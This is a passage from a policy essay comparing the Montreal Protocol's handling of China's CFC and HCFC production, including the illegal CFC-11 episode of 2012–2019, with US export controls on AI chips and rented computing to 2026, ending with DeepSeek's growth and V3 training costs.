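UNEP and the World Bank both stressed that China had finished two and a half years ahead of the 2010 deadline. The treaty already required developing countries to be 85% below their baseline from 2007, so finishing early removed only the last 15% for two and a half years. On a baseline of about 50,000 tonnes, that is roughly 17,000 tonnes, or four months of output at the 1998 rate. China's larger achievement was keeping to a shrinking limit for eight years as the biggest producer.

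China could still make CFCs after the plants closed. Yang (2023), in *Growing Apart*, notes that China has the world's largest reserves of fluorite, the mineral that supplies the fluorine in CFCs. In December 2013 the World Bank rated the risk to the project's results as negligible, but by then illegal production of CFC-11 had probably begun.

### Paying again for HCFCs

Many users had switched from CFCs to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do far less harm to ozone, and in 2007 the treaty's members agreed to end those sooner as well. China was again the largest producer. In April 2013 the fund agreed to pay it up to $385 million over 17 years to end HCFC production by 2030. UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) gives the figure as $380 million and says that China made 92% of the developing world's HCFCs, so developing countries as a group could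 not have met the treaty's targets without it.

This second agreement kept the yearly checks and closed some gaps. China would receive $95 million over the first four years, and the fund would verify the cuts before it released more. Any interest China earned on the money would reduce later payments. Plants that took the money could not switch to making HCFCs as raw material for other chemicals, a use the treaty does not limit. China also agreed to retire idle capacity, which its producers could otherwise have used to expand again.

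By September 2014 China had closed five production lines. The World Bank's *China Announces Major Reduction in Ozone Depleting Gases on International Ozone Day* (2014) reports that China cut output by 58,864 tonnes, more than the 47,000 tonnes planned for 2015, and capacity by 88,000 tonnes.

The fund paid about $1,600 to $2,000 per tonne of yearly HCFC output, depending on whether one counts the actual or the planned cut. That is less than it paid for CFCs, but HCFCs do much less damage to the ozone layer. UNEP equates 4.3 million tonnes of HCFCs with 300,000 ODP tonnes, which implies an average ODP of only 0.07. The fund therefore paid $23,000 to $29,000 per ODP tonne, eight to ten times the CFC price before adjusting for inflation. It was compensating owners for what their factories were worth to them, which has little to do with how much harm the factories did. HCFCs also warm the climate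 strongly, which gave donors another reason to pay.

China was by then the world's second-largest economy, but it remained eligible because eligibility depended on its use of CFCs and halons per head before 1999, not on income. The $385 million came on top of $265 million that the fund had granted in July 2011 to cut China's HCFC consumption, according to IISD (2011), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations.

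The United States and Japan both sat on the committee that approved the 2013 agreement. Large payments to China's chemical industry were therefore still politically possible more than twenty years after China joined the treaty, at least for an industry that no donor saw as a strategic threat.

Donors worried about paying twice, because the fund had paid some factories in developing countries to convert from CFCs to HCFCs and then had to decide whether to pay them again to give up HCFCs. Its agreement with India ruled out a second payment, even if members later changed the treaty. In 2007 members told the committee to revise its rules on second conversions, but by 2015 it had still not agreed on guidelines for HCFC producers and had approved China's funding without them.

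## The illegal return of CFC-11 production in China, 2012–2019

Between 2002 and 2012 the amount of CFC-11 in the air fell at a steady rate. Old insulating foam was still leaking the gas, but governments had reported almost no production since 2006. By 2015–2017 the amount was falling about half as fast. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues concluded in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that somebody was probably making the chemical again, in breach of the Montreal Protocol, which required production to end by 2010.

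### How scientists found the emissions

Stephen Montzka works at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which measures the air at remote sites around the world. The slowdown in the decline of CFC-11 did not by itself prove new production, because the gas breaks down in the stratosphere and a change in air circulation there can leave more of it near the ground. But the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also widened by 50%, as one would expect if emissions in the north had risen. After 2012, autumn samples from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii that were high in CFC-11 also began to show high levels of HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, two industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large amounts.

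CFC-11 stays in the air for more than 50 years on average, so researchers can estimate emissions from how quickly the total amount falls. Montzka and his colleagues put emissions at about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 and 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. Using more detailed models that included changes in winds, they found that circulation might explain up to half of the increase. But the difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres had widened, and it did not widen in any run that held emissions constant, so some of the increase had to come from higher emissions.

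Old foam seemed an unlikely alternative source. Products around the world still held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2008, but they would have had to release it at twice the rate of 15 years earlier to explain the measurements. Demolishing old buildings should also have raised emissions in rich countries first, but US emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. According to Feng in *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*, the treaty's technical panel calculated that 13,000 tonnes was equivalent to scrapping 13 million large refrigerators every year.

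This was under 4% of the late-1980s peak in CFC-11 emissions, but it slowed the decline of chlorine in the lower atmosphere by about 22%.

Mauna Loa is too far from Asia to show which country was responsible, so Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used two stations much closer to China. The stations are at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, and they measure the air often enough to record individual plumes of pollution. The team used weather data to simulate how plumes travel, then worked out which regions' emissions could have produced the readings, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from Shandong, Hebei and the provinces around them.

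The central estimates imply that eastern China accounted for a little over half of the global increase, but given the margins of error, the true share could be under a quarter or close to all of it. Nobody has located the source of the rest, partly because few monitoring stations cover Africa, South America and other parts of Asia. The researchers called for more stations for this reason in a 2019 article in The Conversation.

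### The undercover investigation

After the *Nature* paper suggested a source in eastern Asia, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a UK non-profit that investigates environmental crime, began contacting Chinese foam companies. Polyurethane foam is made with a blowing agent, a chemical that turns to gas and fills the plastic with bubbles, and CFC-11 works very well as one. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) reported that eighteen companies in ten provinces had confirmed using CFC-11, mostly for rigid insulation foam.

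Clare Perry of the EIA told a scientific meeting in Vienna that the agency had contacted 25 companies, and that four makers of flexible foam denied using CFC-11 (Perry 2019, *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Illegal CFC-11 Use*). Investigators visited four factories in Hebei, where three said they used CFC-11 in over 90% of their products and the fourth said 70–80%. The companies said small underground factories in Hebei, Shandong and Inner Mongolia supplied the CFC-11, and one said these factories regularly changed location.

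At first EIA had little evidence beyond what the companies said. In November 2018, EIA's *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs* announced that laboratory tests had confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples. Yang says EIA bought the samples online, but EIA says the companies under investigation provided them. The samples came from only three companies, all in the Dacheng area, so they are good evidence that those companies were telling the truth but weak evidence about the whole industry.

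EIA also estimated the industry's total emissions, though the result looks more reliable than it is. Perry put China's rigid foam market in 2015 at 2.7 million tonnes and assumed that 70% of it contained CFC-11, at 10% of the foam's weight, which gives 189,000 tonnes of CFC-11 for the year. She assumed that spray foam, 11% of the market, lost a quarter of its CFC-11 to the air during manufacture and that other rigid foam lost 5%. The average loss is then 7.2%, or about 13,600 tonnes, which is very close to the atmospheric estimate.

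But 189,000 tonnes is more than three times what all of China's legal CFC plants made at their 1998 peak, and hidden workshops are unlikely to have made that much. Either fewer foam makers used CFC-11 than EIA's contacts claimed, or more of it escaped during production than EIA assumed. Perry listed both quantities as major uncertainties.

### Why it paid to cheat

The main legal alternative to CFC-11 was HCFC-141b, one of the HCFCs that China began to cut in 2013. Some foam makers told the *New York Times* that shortages and rising prices of HCFC-141b had driven them to illegal suppliers. Newer substitutes that do almost no harm to ozone were expensive, and foreign companies controlled their supply.

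Demand for foam was growing quickly at the same time. The government tightened fire and energy-efficiency standards for buildings in 2012, and richer urban consumers were buying more chilled food, which needs insulated storage. According to EIA, the rigid foam market grew by nearly 60% between 2012 and 2015. EIA hypothesizes that the squeeze on HCFCs and the new standards together pushed manufacturers back to CFC-11, which fits the timing of the emissions. If EIA is right, closing one set of legal plants made illegal production more profitable.

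*Investigation links chlorofluorocarbon rise to Chinese foam producers* (Global Insulation, 2018) reports that one company told EIA HCFC-141b cost $150 a tonne more than CFC-11. A workshop making 1,000 tonnes of foam a year, with blowing agent as a tenth of the weight, would save $15,000 a year by switching to CFC-11. The saving was modest, but competitors were making it too, and CFC-11 also made better foam.

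Cheating was also easy to hide. Suppliers mixed CFC-11 into "white agent", the liquid blend that foam makers buy, so an inspector had to test the blend to find it. EIA estimated that as many as 3,500 small and medium-sized companies could have switched to CFC-11. Yang notes that holding so many small foam companies to the same strict checks as the chemical producers would not have been cost-effective.

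### China's response

EIA gave the Chinese authorities the names of nineteen companies in June and early July 2018. It handed out its report at a treaty meeting in Vienna that July, where NOAA also presented its findings. China's delegates agreed to discuss the emissions but denounced the report, saying it relied on uncorroborated information gathered through social media. They said inspectors had found no evidence of CFC-11 at nine of the nineteen companies, while nine other cases were still open and one was awaiting test results. They spoke more warmly of the *Nature* paper but suggested that scientists warn the governments concerned before publishing.

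Japan's delegate said it might be hard to keep supporting the Multilateral Fund at its current level if production was continuing in countries that received its money. The fund's agreement with China on HCFC production ran until 2030, so China had a financial as well as a reputational reason to settle the matter quickly.

Officials at the environment ministry were still denying any gap in regulation that summer, according to Feng. But by August the Chinese embassy in London had acknowledged that inspectors had found two illegal producers, in Henan and Liaoning. The ministry began a nationwide campaign that month, and by October inspectors had visited 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in products from ten of them. At the next meeting of the treaty's members, in Quito in November, China acknowledged its "extremely weak ODS monitoring system" (ODS stands for ozone-depleting substances).

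Officials seized 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11 and 177.6 tonnes of raw materials at the two illegal plants. At first sight, the seizure seems too small to fit the atmospheric estimates. They put eastern China's extra emissions at 7,000 tonnes a year, or about 19 tonnes a day, so the seized CFC-11 equals about a day and a half of the extra emissions.

The 29.9 tonnes seized, however, is no guide to how much the illegal industry had been making. It was the stock on two sites when inspectors arrived, whereas the atmospheric figure of 13,000 tonnes is a yearly global total for gas that had already escaped. The inspections also began three months after the *Nature* paper and a month after EIA's report, which gave producers time to sell their stock or move.

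The inspectors' ten companies out of 1,172 are similarly hard to compare with EIA's eighteen out of 25. EIA was looking for companies that used CFC-11, and sales staff may have exaggerated how common it was. By the time the inspectors arrived, every foam maker knew they were looking for CFC-11. The true share was probably between the two.

### The fall in emissions and the new rules

Readings from Gosan and Hateruma showed that CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021). That was below the annual average of roughly 7,000 tonnes for 2008–2012, before the increase began. EIA (2021) noted that the global concentration was falling as before.

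Yang credits the enforcement campaigns. Pressure within the industry may also have helped, since the plastics processors' trade association called for a boycott of illegal blowing agents during the inspections. Most of the fall came within about a year of the first reports. An unknown amount of CFC-11 remains in the foam and will leak out for decades.

China ran a second nationwide campaign in the summer of 2019, with inspectors carrying portable detectors. Across the two campaigns, inspectors tested products from over 1,000 foam makers and suppliers of the blends, and found three illegal CFC-11 plants, all small and hidden. The government also set up a hotline, paid people who reported violations, and began monitoring carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11.

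Some of the gaps China closed in its enforcement were surprisingly basic. Officials had no standard method for detecting banned chemicals in industrial products, so the environment ministry ordered six agencies to develop the capacity. In September 2019 the ministry had to issue a legal opinion stating that "production without a permit" covered chemicals that China had already phased out as well as those still under quota. The State Council did not substantially raise penalties until January 2024, more than five years after the scandal.

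China's national plan for 2025–2030 extends control to sales by requiring all vendors to register and online platforms to block unauthorized sales, according to Climate Cooperation China's *China releases 2025–2030 national plan for the implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025). The plan also bans HCFC-141b in foam from mid-2026. This removes the cheap legal alternative to CFC-11, so the incentive that probably brought CFC-11 back could return if the newer substitutes are still expensive.

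### Why national licences need an outside check

China's quota system worked roughly as intended. About 50 companies legally make ozone-depleting chemicals in China, under strict quotas and frequent inspection, and nothing in the record suggests that they made the illegal CFC-11. Companies outside that group made it, and a licensing office learns very little about companies that do not apply for licences.

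Some Chinese officials did know about the illegal production, however. Between 2010 and mid-2018 they dealt with fourteen cases of illegal CFC-11 production and destroyed 84 tonnes. Perry also quotes a 2016 official environmental report from Shandong that described a "large volume" of illegal CFC-11 in the foam industry. The report came two years before the *Nature* paper, and Shandong was one of the two provinces where Rigby's team later found most of the increase. Perhaps the ministry never saw the report, or treated each case as a local crime. Either way, local knowledge led to a national campaign only after foreigners had published their findings.

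The foreign evidence worked because NOAA, the Korean and Japanese stations and EIA did not depend on Chinese permission or figures. Independent evidence would also matter for any limit that a government enforces through its own licences, including one on AI, but training a model does not leave a trace in the air as CFC-11 production does.

Outside measurement was also slow and imprecise. Emissions rose from about 2013, but nobody raised the alarm until the *Nature* paper appeared in 2018. The global estimate had a margin of error of 5,000 tonnes a year, so a single hidden plant emitting a few hundred tonnes would have gone unnoticed. Catching one would have required inspections or informants.

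China also cooperated partly because little was at stake. The illegal producers were small private workshops in an industry whose legal firms had already moved away from CFC-11, and Beijing gave up nothing of strategic value by closing them. Other governments made no formal finding against China and imposed no penalty. If the central government had wanted the production to continue, the air measurements would have exposed the breach but not ended it.

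The treaty's members have been slow to improve monitoring. One member called it alarming that outsiders had detected the violation, and in 2019 members asked their scientific panel to identify gaps in the monitoring network. Five years later they approved $400,000 to assess possible sites for new stations, about 0.1% of what the treaty's fund had promised China for closing its HCFC plants.

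## US export controls on AI chips and rented computing power, 2022–2026

Members of the ozone treaty threatened to stop selling CFCs to other countries unless they joined. The US government, by contrast, cut Chinese AI developers off from the specialized chips used to train and run large models, and did not offer to restore the supply in return for limits on what they built. Over four years, it extended these export controls beyond chips shipped to China to cover computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

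### Chips and companies, 2022–2025

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licences, released the first of these rules on 7 October 2022. It restricted sales of advanced computing chips to China, as well as transactions for supercomputers and advanced chipmaking, according to *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Since then, exporters have needed a licence to send China Nvidia's H100, a chip that companies use to train large models.

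The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the aim of its controls as restricting China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". Later rules had a wider aim. The December 2024 package added controls on the fast memory that AI chips need. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) summarizes that package as an attempt to delay Chinese AI and impair China's chip industry. The Multilateral Fund, by contrast, had paid for a plant in Xi'an so that China could make a CFC substitute domestically.

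BIS had already closed some gaps in the first rule in October 2023, with effect from 17 November, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) explains. Chinese AI companies had been ordering chips through affiliates abroad, according to *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Once the change took effect, exporters needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, as they did to supply the parent.

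BIS also puts individual companies on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from selling them American technology without a licence. Huawei, which makes China's best-known AI chips, is on the list. In January 2025 BIS added Zhipu (also called Z.ai), the developer of the GLM models (Lamba, 2025, *OpenAI says China's Zhipu AI gaining ground amid Beijing's global AI push*). BIS alleged that Zhipu had helped modernize China's military, which the company disputed.

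A listing covers only the companies it names. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to their affiliates, but six weeks later it suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026), a digest of official notices, lists an extension, so BIS has apparently prolonged the suspension.

### Renting chips abroad

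A Chinese company that could not import H100s could still use them over the internet, for example by renting time on them at a data centre in Malaysia, training a model there and downloading the result. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the supplier sent no goods, software or technology to the customer.

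According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced American AI chips as the rules on direct sales tightened, and smugglers probably took some of these chips on to China.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS warned instead that supplying data centres that train models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial renting of computing power could continue.

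The May announcement also left it unclear whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could now buy chips outright. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to these subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) noted that it was unclear how many chips exporters had shipped in the meantime, and BIS did not require data centres to stop using those chips.

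By 2026, Chinese developers relied heavily on rented computing power. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026) describes a report by the investment firm Natixis, which cites an estimate that China rents 23% of its computing power overseas, about two-thirds of it in South-East Asia (15% of the Chinese total). Natixis also estimated that 32% of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had Chinese owners or tenants. The share could be as high as 63%, because many tenants are unknown.

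### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, BIS released an interim final rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November while the agency was still collecting comments. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned four days before the release in a scandal linked to alleged chip smuggling, but he returned within two weeks.

The rule applies to hardware. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that gives companies headquartered in China more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power. The same applies to customers from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

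TPP (total processing performance) measures how fast a chip can calculate:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{trillions of multiply-accumulates per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition, so the formula counts each one as two operations. An H100 can do about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. At that rate, 757 H100s fall just below the 12,000,000 threshold and 758 exceed it, and 758 fit in only 95 standard eight-chip servers. Nvidia's newer B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, so 223 of them exceed the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice the threshold amount of computing power each year without a licence.

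The threshold limits how fast the rented chips can work but not how long a customer can keep them. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 757 H100s would take nearly 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A patient developer could therefore train a fairly large model without anyone needing a licence, but a competitor with 20,000 H100s could do the same work in about two weeks.

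BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", which share work over a network as if they were one facility, so operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting chips between them. Unlinked sites seem to count individually, so a Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 H100s in each of several countries and use them to run finished models or train small ones. Training one large model across all the sites would need a network between them, which would presumably make them linked.

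It is less clear how BIS would count several Chinese customers at one site. WilmerHale describes the total as the combined access of all restricted companies, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing power provided to "a" restricted company. Under WilmerHale's reading, two unrelated Chinese start-ups renting 400 H100s each would put the data centre over the threshold.

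The rule counts a company as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself is. It also covers data centres whose non-Chinese customers train models for Chinese companies or supply models to them, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Without this provision, a Chinese developer could have hired a foreign firm to rent the chips.

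BIS therefore expects chip sellers to obtain a data centre's own customer checks, including whether Chinese persons directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. If a data-centre operator bought its chips legally and later starts renting computing power above the threshold to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs authorization.

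The rule exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or content, provided the supplier reports it to BIS. Computing for systems that generate text or images does not qualify.

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any purpose, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight lists a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which most other law firms' summaries omit. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department could also impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Like Article 4 of the ozone treaty, this would use trade to pressure third countries, but a single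 government would decide when to do so.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS guidance of 1 December confirmed that this period ends on 17 February 2027. BIS will decide these applications case by case, whereas by default it refuses licences for most direct sales to China. It will be unclear how strict the rule is until BIS decides the first applications.

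BIS also now claims that some past rentals were illegal because the 2023 rule already covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. It encourages violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for every part of the new rule, because BIS had previously lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its powers to cloud computing but has not passed Congress.

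The rule does not cover chips in American data centres, because they have not been exported, so Chinese companies can still rent them. The US government could monitor such rentals much more easily than rentals in Johor, which may be why it left this route open, but the law firms' summaries do not give a reason.

### Effects reported by early December

In early December the rule had been in force for about two weeks, and existing rentals could continue until February. Most of the reported effects therefore come from companies preparing to lose computing power they still had.

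The best-documented effects are on the data centres. Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing capacity, said that Asian operators who had counted on Chinese tenants, whom he did not name, were trying to resell spare capacity to American buyers. According to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), his company's index showed the hourly price of renting a B300 falling 7% from the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19. But the price had already started falling during October, before the rule, and was still 58% higher than a year earlier, so the index is weaker evidence of idle capacity than Jain's account.

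Lenders and suppliers also became cautious. Natixis reported that lenders had frozen a $480 million loan for Nvidia hardware. The *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries. BIS put Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the smuggling allegations, on the Entity List. One of Megaspeed's landlords then told lenders that it was ending contracts for 18 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia, according to unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026).

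The evidence that the rule has affected AI developers comes mostly from unnamed sources. According to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026), the technology news site The Information cited two people who said that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million contract to rent B300s in Indonesia. Moonshot declined to comment. At Liquid Compute's October price, that sum would rent about 2,200 chips for one year or 740 for three, so the deal would almost certainly have needed a licence. Moonshot had agreed to pay about half upfront, compared with a typical 15%.

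*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, also relies on unnamed people for its main claims. They said that Moonshot could take a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it lost all overseas computing, and that its next flagship might not appear until mid-2027. Zhipu had not released GLM-5.5 in November as planned, and the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

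The rule is unlikely to have caused Zhipu's delay so far, because the model was due in the same month that the rule came out and existing rentals were still allowed. One of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to American companies' defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on a more capable model's outputs. Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November and claimed that it performed as well as models three or four times its size.

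In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests a way to tell the two causes apart. Defences against distillation mainly slow the refinement of existing models, so they affect intermediate releases first. Limits on renting computing power mainly affect pretraining, the long computation that gives a new flagship model its basic abilities. If Chinese companies release updates on time in 2027 but their flagship models are late, the chip rules are the more likely cause.

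Tencent and Alibaba told investors that Chinese AI companies would increasingly have to rely on domestic chips, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training its next Qwen models on its own chips. The founder of an education company said the rule had barely affected firms that only build applications, because few of them train their own models.

### Slower developers or a separate supply chain

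Supporters think the controls hold Chinese developers back, while critics think the controls mainly encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would leave other governments with no supply to restrict.

Chinese AI models appeared to be only months behind the frontier after four years of export controls. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were three to six months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The same article reports that the research group Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the gap could reach nine months. For most of those four years, however, Chinese developers could rent the chips they were not allowed to buy and train on the outputs of American models. The small gap is therefore weak evidence of how they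 would fare if both routes closed.

Other evidence suggests that the chip shortage did hurt Chinese developers. Moonshot would probably not have offered half the price upfront if good chips had been easy to find in China. In August 2025 DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

Critics of the controls often cite Zhipu. An opinion article in the Hindustan Times, *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy* (2025), argued that the company's success after its blacklisting proved the restrictions counterproductive, because its GLM-4.5 model ran on only eight of Nvidia's H20 chips. Nvidia, an American company, designed the H20 to comply with the export rules, so Zhipu's use of it does not show that Zhipu no longer needed American suppliers. Running a finished model also takes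 far fewer chips than training one, and the article gives no information about the chips Zhipu used for training.

What Chinese companies did next is better evidence for the critics. In July 2025 Chinese model developers and chipmakers formed an alliance, and Huawei showed a system that links 384 of its AI chips. Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements* cites analysts who found that it outperformed Nvidia's 72-chip system on some measures. Huawei made up for weaker chips by using more than five times as many. Its individual chips remain far behind. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin can do 25 times as many low-precision operations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT.

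It is unclear how much of this push the controls caused. Semafor reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei chips, and that Beijing had warned companies against buying the H20 even though Nvidia could sell it to them. The Chinese government would probably have supported a domestic chip industry without American restrictions, though Chinese companies might have bought fewer of its chips.

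The Chinese supply chain is still subject to foreign control. US export controls issued in December 2024 restricted the memory it needs, and the November 2026 rule made it harder for foreign factories to manufacture chips that Chinese companies design.

Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term but thinks the switch could make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. If he is right, supporters of the controls are describing the near term and critics are describing the longer term.

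In the participation condition, the avoided trade loss ($T$) counts as a reason to join an agreement only if joining ends the threat. Chinese developers have no agreement to join, so $T$ is currently zero, however much the export controls hurt them. BIS has allowed case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 since January 2026, under its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), but it did not ask for limits on AI in return.

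If Washington offered access to chips in exchange for such limits, the offer would probably be worth more now than in a few years. The ozone treaty's export ban lost most of its effect within a few years as China's own CFC output grew. Advanced chips are far harder to make than CFCs, so the offer should lose value more slowly.

The offer would also be worth more to some companies than to others. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

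## DeepSeek, a developer that grew under chip controls

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026. It grew without foreign aid and did not need a licence to train a model, whereas the Multilateral Fund paid Chinese CFC producers to close plants that needed a state quota to operate.

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, and a month later R1, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Anyone could download either model. Investors began to doubt that AI developers would need so many chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value in one day, according to the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. The team was fairly small. Well over 100 people, including Liang, signed V3's technical report, so the research staff probably numbered in the low hundreds.

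DeepSeek also started with good chips. High-Flyer had reportedly bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the first US export controls in October 2022. DeepSeek trained V3, the model that made many Americans doubt the controls, on H800s. Nvidia made this version of the H100 for China to comply with the controls, and exporters could sell it there without a licence for about a year, until BIS tightened the rules.

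DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. The full version has 1.6 trillion parameters, and The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) calls it the largest open-weight model to date. V4.1 Flash, a smaller model that can also interpret images, followed in September. DeepSeek competes mainly on price. According to the state-run newspaper Global Times (2026), V4 Pro cost $3.96 per million output tokens (words or parts of words), while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5.

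When DeepSeek first sought outside investors, it raised more than $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. Liang had held nearly 90% of the company and contributed about $3 billion himself, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report in Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Most other investors had to buy into a partnership that he manages, and they cannot sell for five years. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March and Anthropic $65 billion in May, according to Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* (2026). DeepSeek's round was about 6% the size of OpenAI's.

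### What V3 cost

The claim that DeepSeek built a frontier model for under $6 million comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Pretraining took 180,000 H800-hours for each trillion tokens of text, and V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes 2,664,000 hours. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000 hours. Post-training, which refines a model's answers, took 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

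$$(2{,}664{,}000 + 119{,}000 + 5{,}000)\ \text{hours} \times 2\ \text{dollars} = 5{,}576{,}000\ \text{dollars}$$

The report states that the headline figure covers only the final training of V3 and leaves out earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of the 2,048 H800 chips that DeepSeek owned and used for the training. At an assumed $30,000 each, those chips would have cost about $61 million, eleven times the headline figure. The cost of developing the R1-series model that DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning is not included either.

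The figure is therefore comparable with the computing cost of another company's final training run, but not with its whole budget. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas for training cost to a model of V3's design and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, 10% fewer than DeepSeek reported. This shows that the reported final run is plausible, but not how many trial runs came first. US security agencies also argue that the $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained from American models, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

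The cluster of 2,048 H800s is above the licence threshold in the November 2026 rule on rented computing power. An H800 does the low-precision arithmetic of AI training as fast as an H100, so the cluster has a combined TPP of about 32 million, 2.7 times the threshold. A foreign data centre would need a licence to rent DeepSeek a cluster of that size, but the rule would not cover chips that DeepSeek owns in China.

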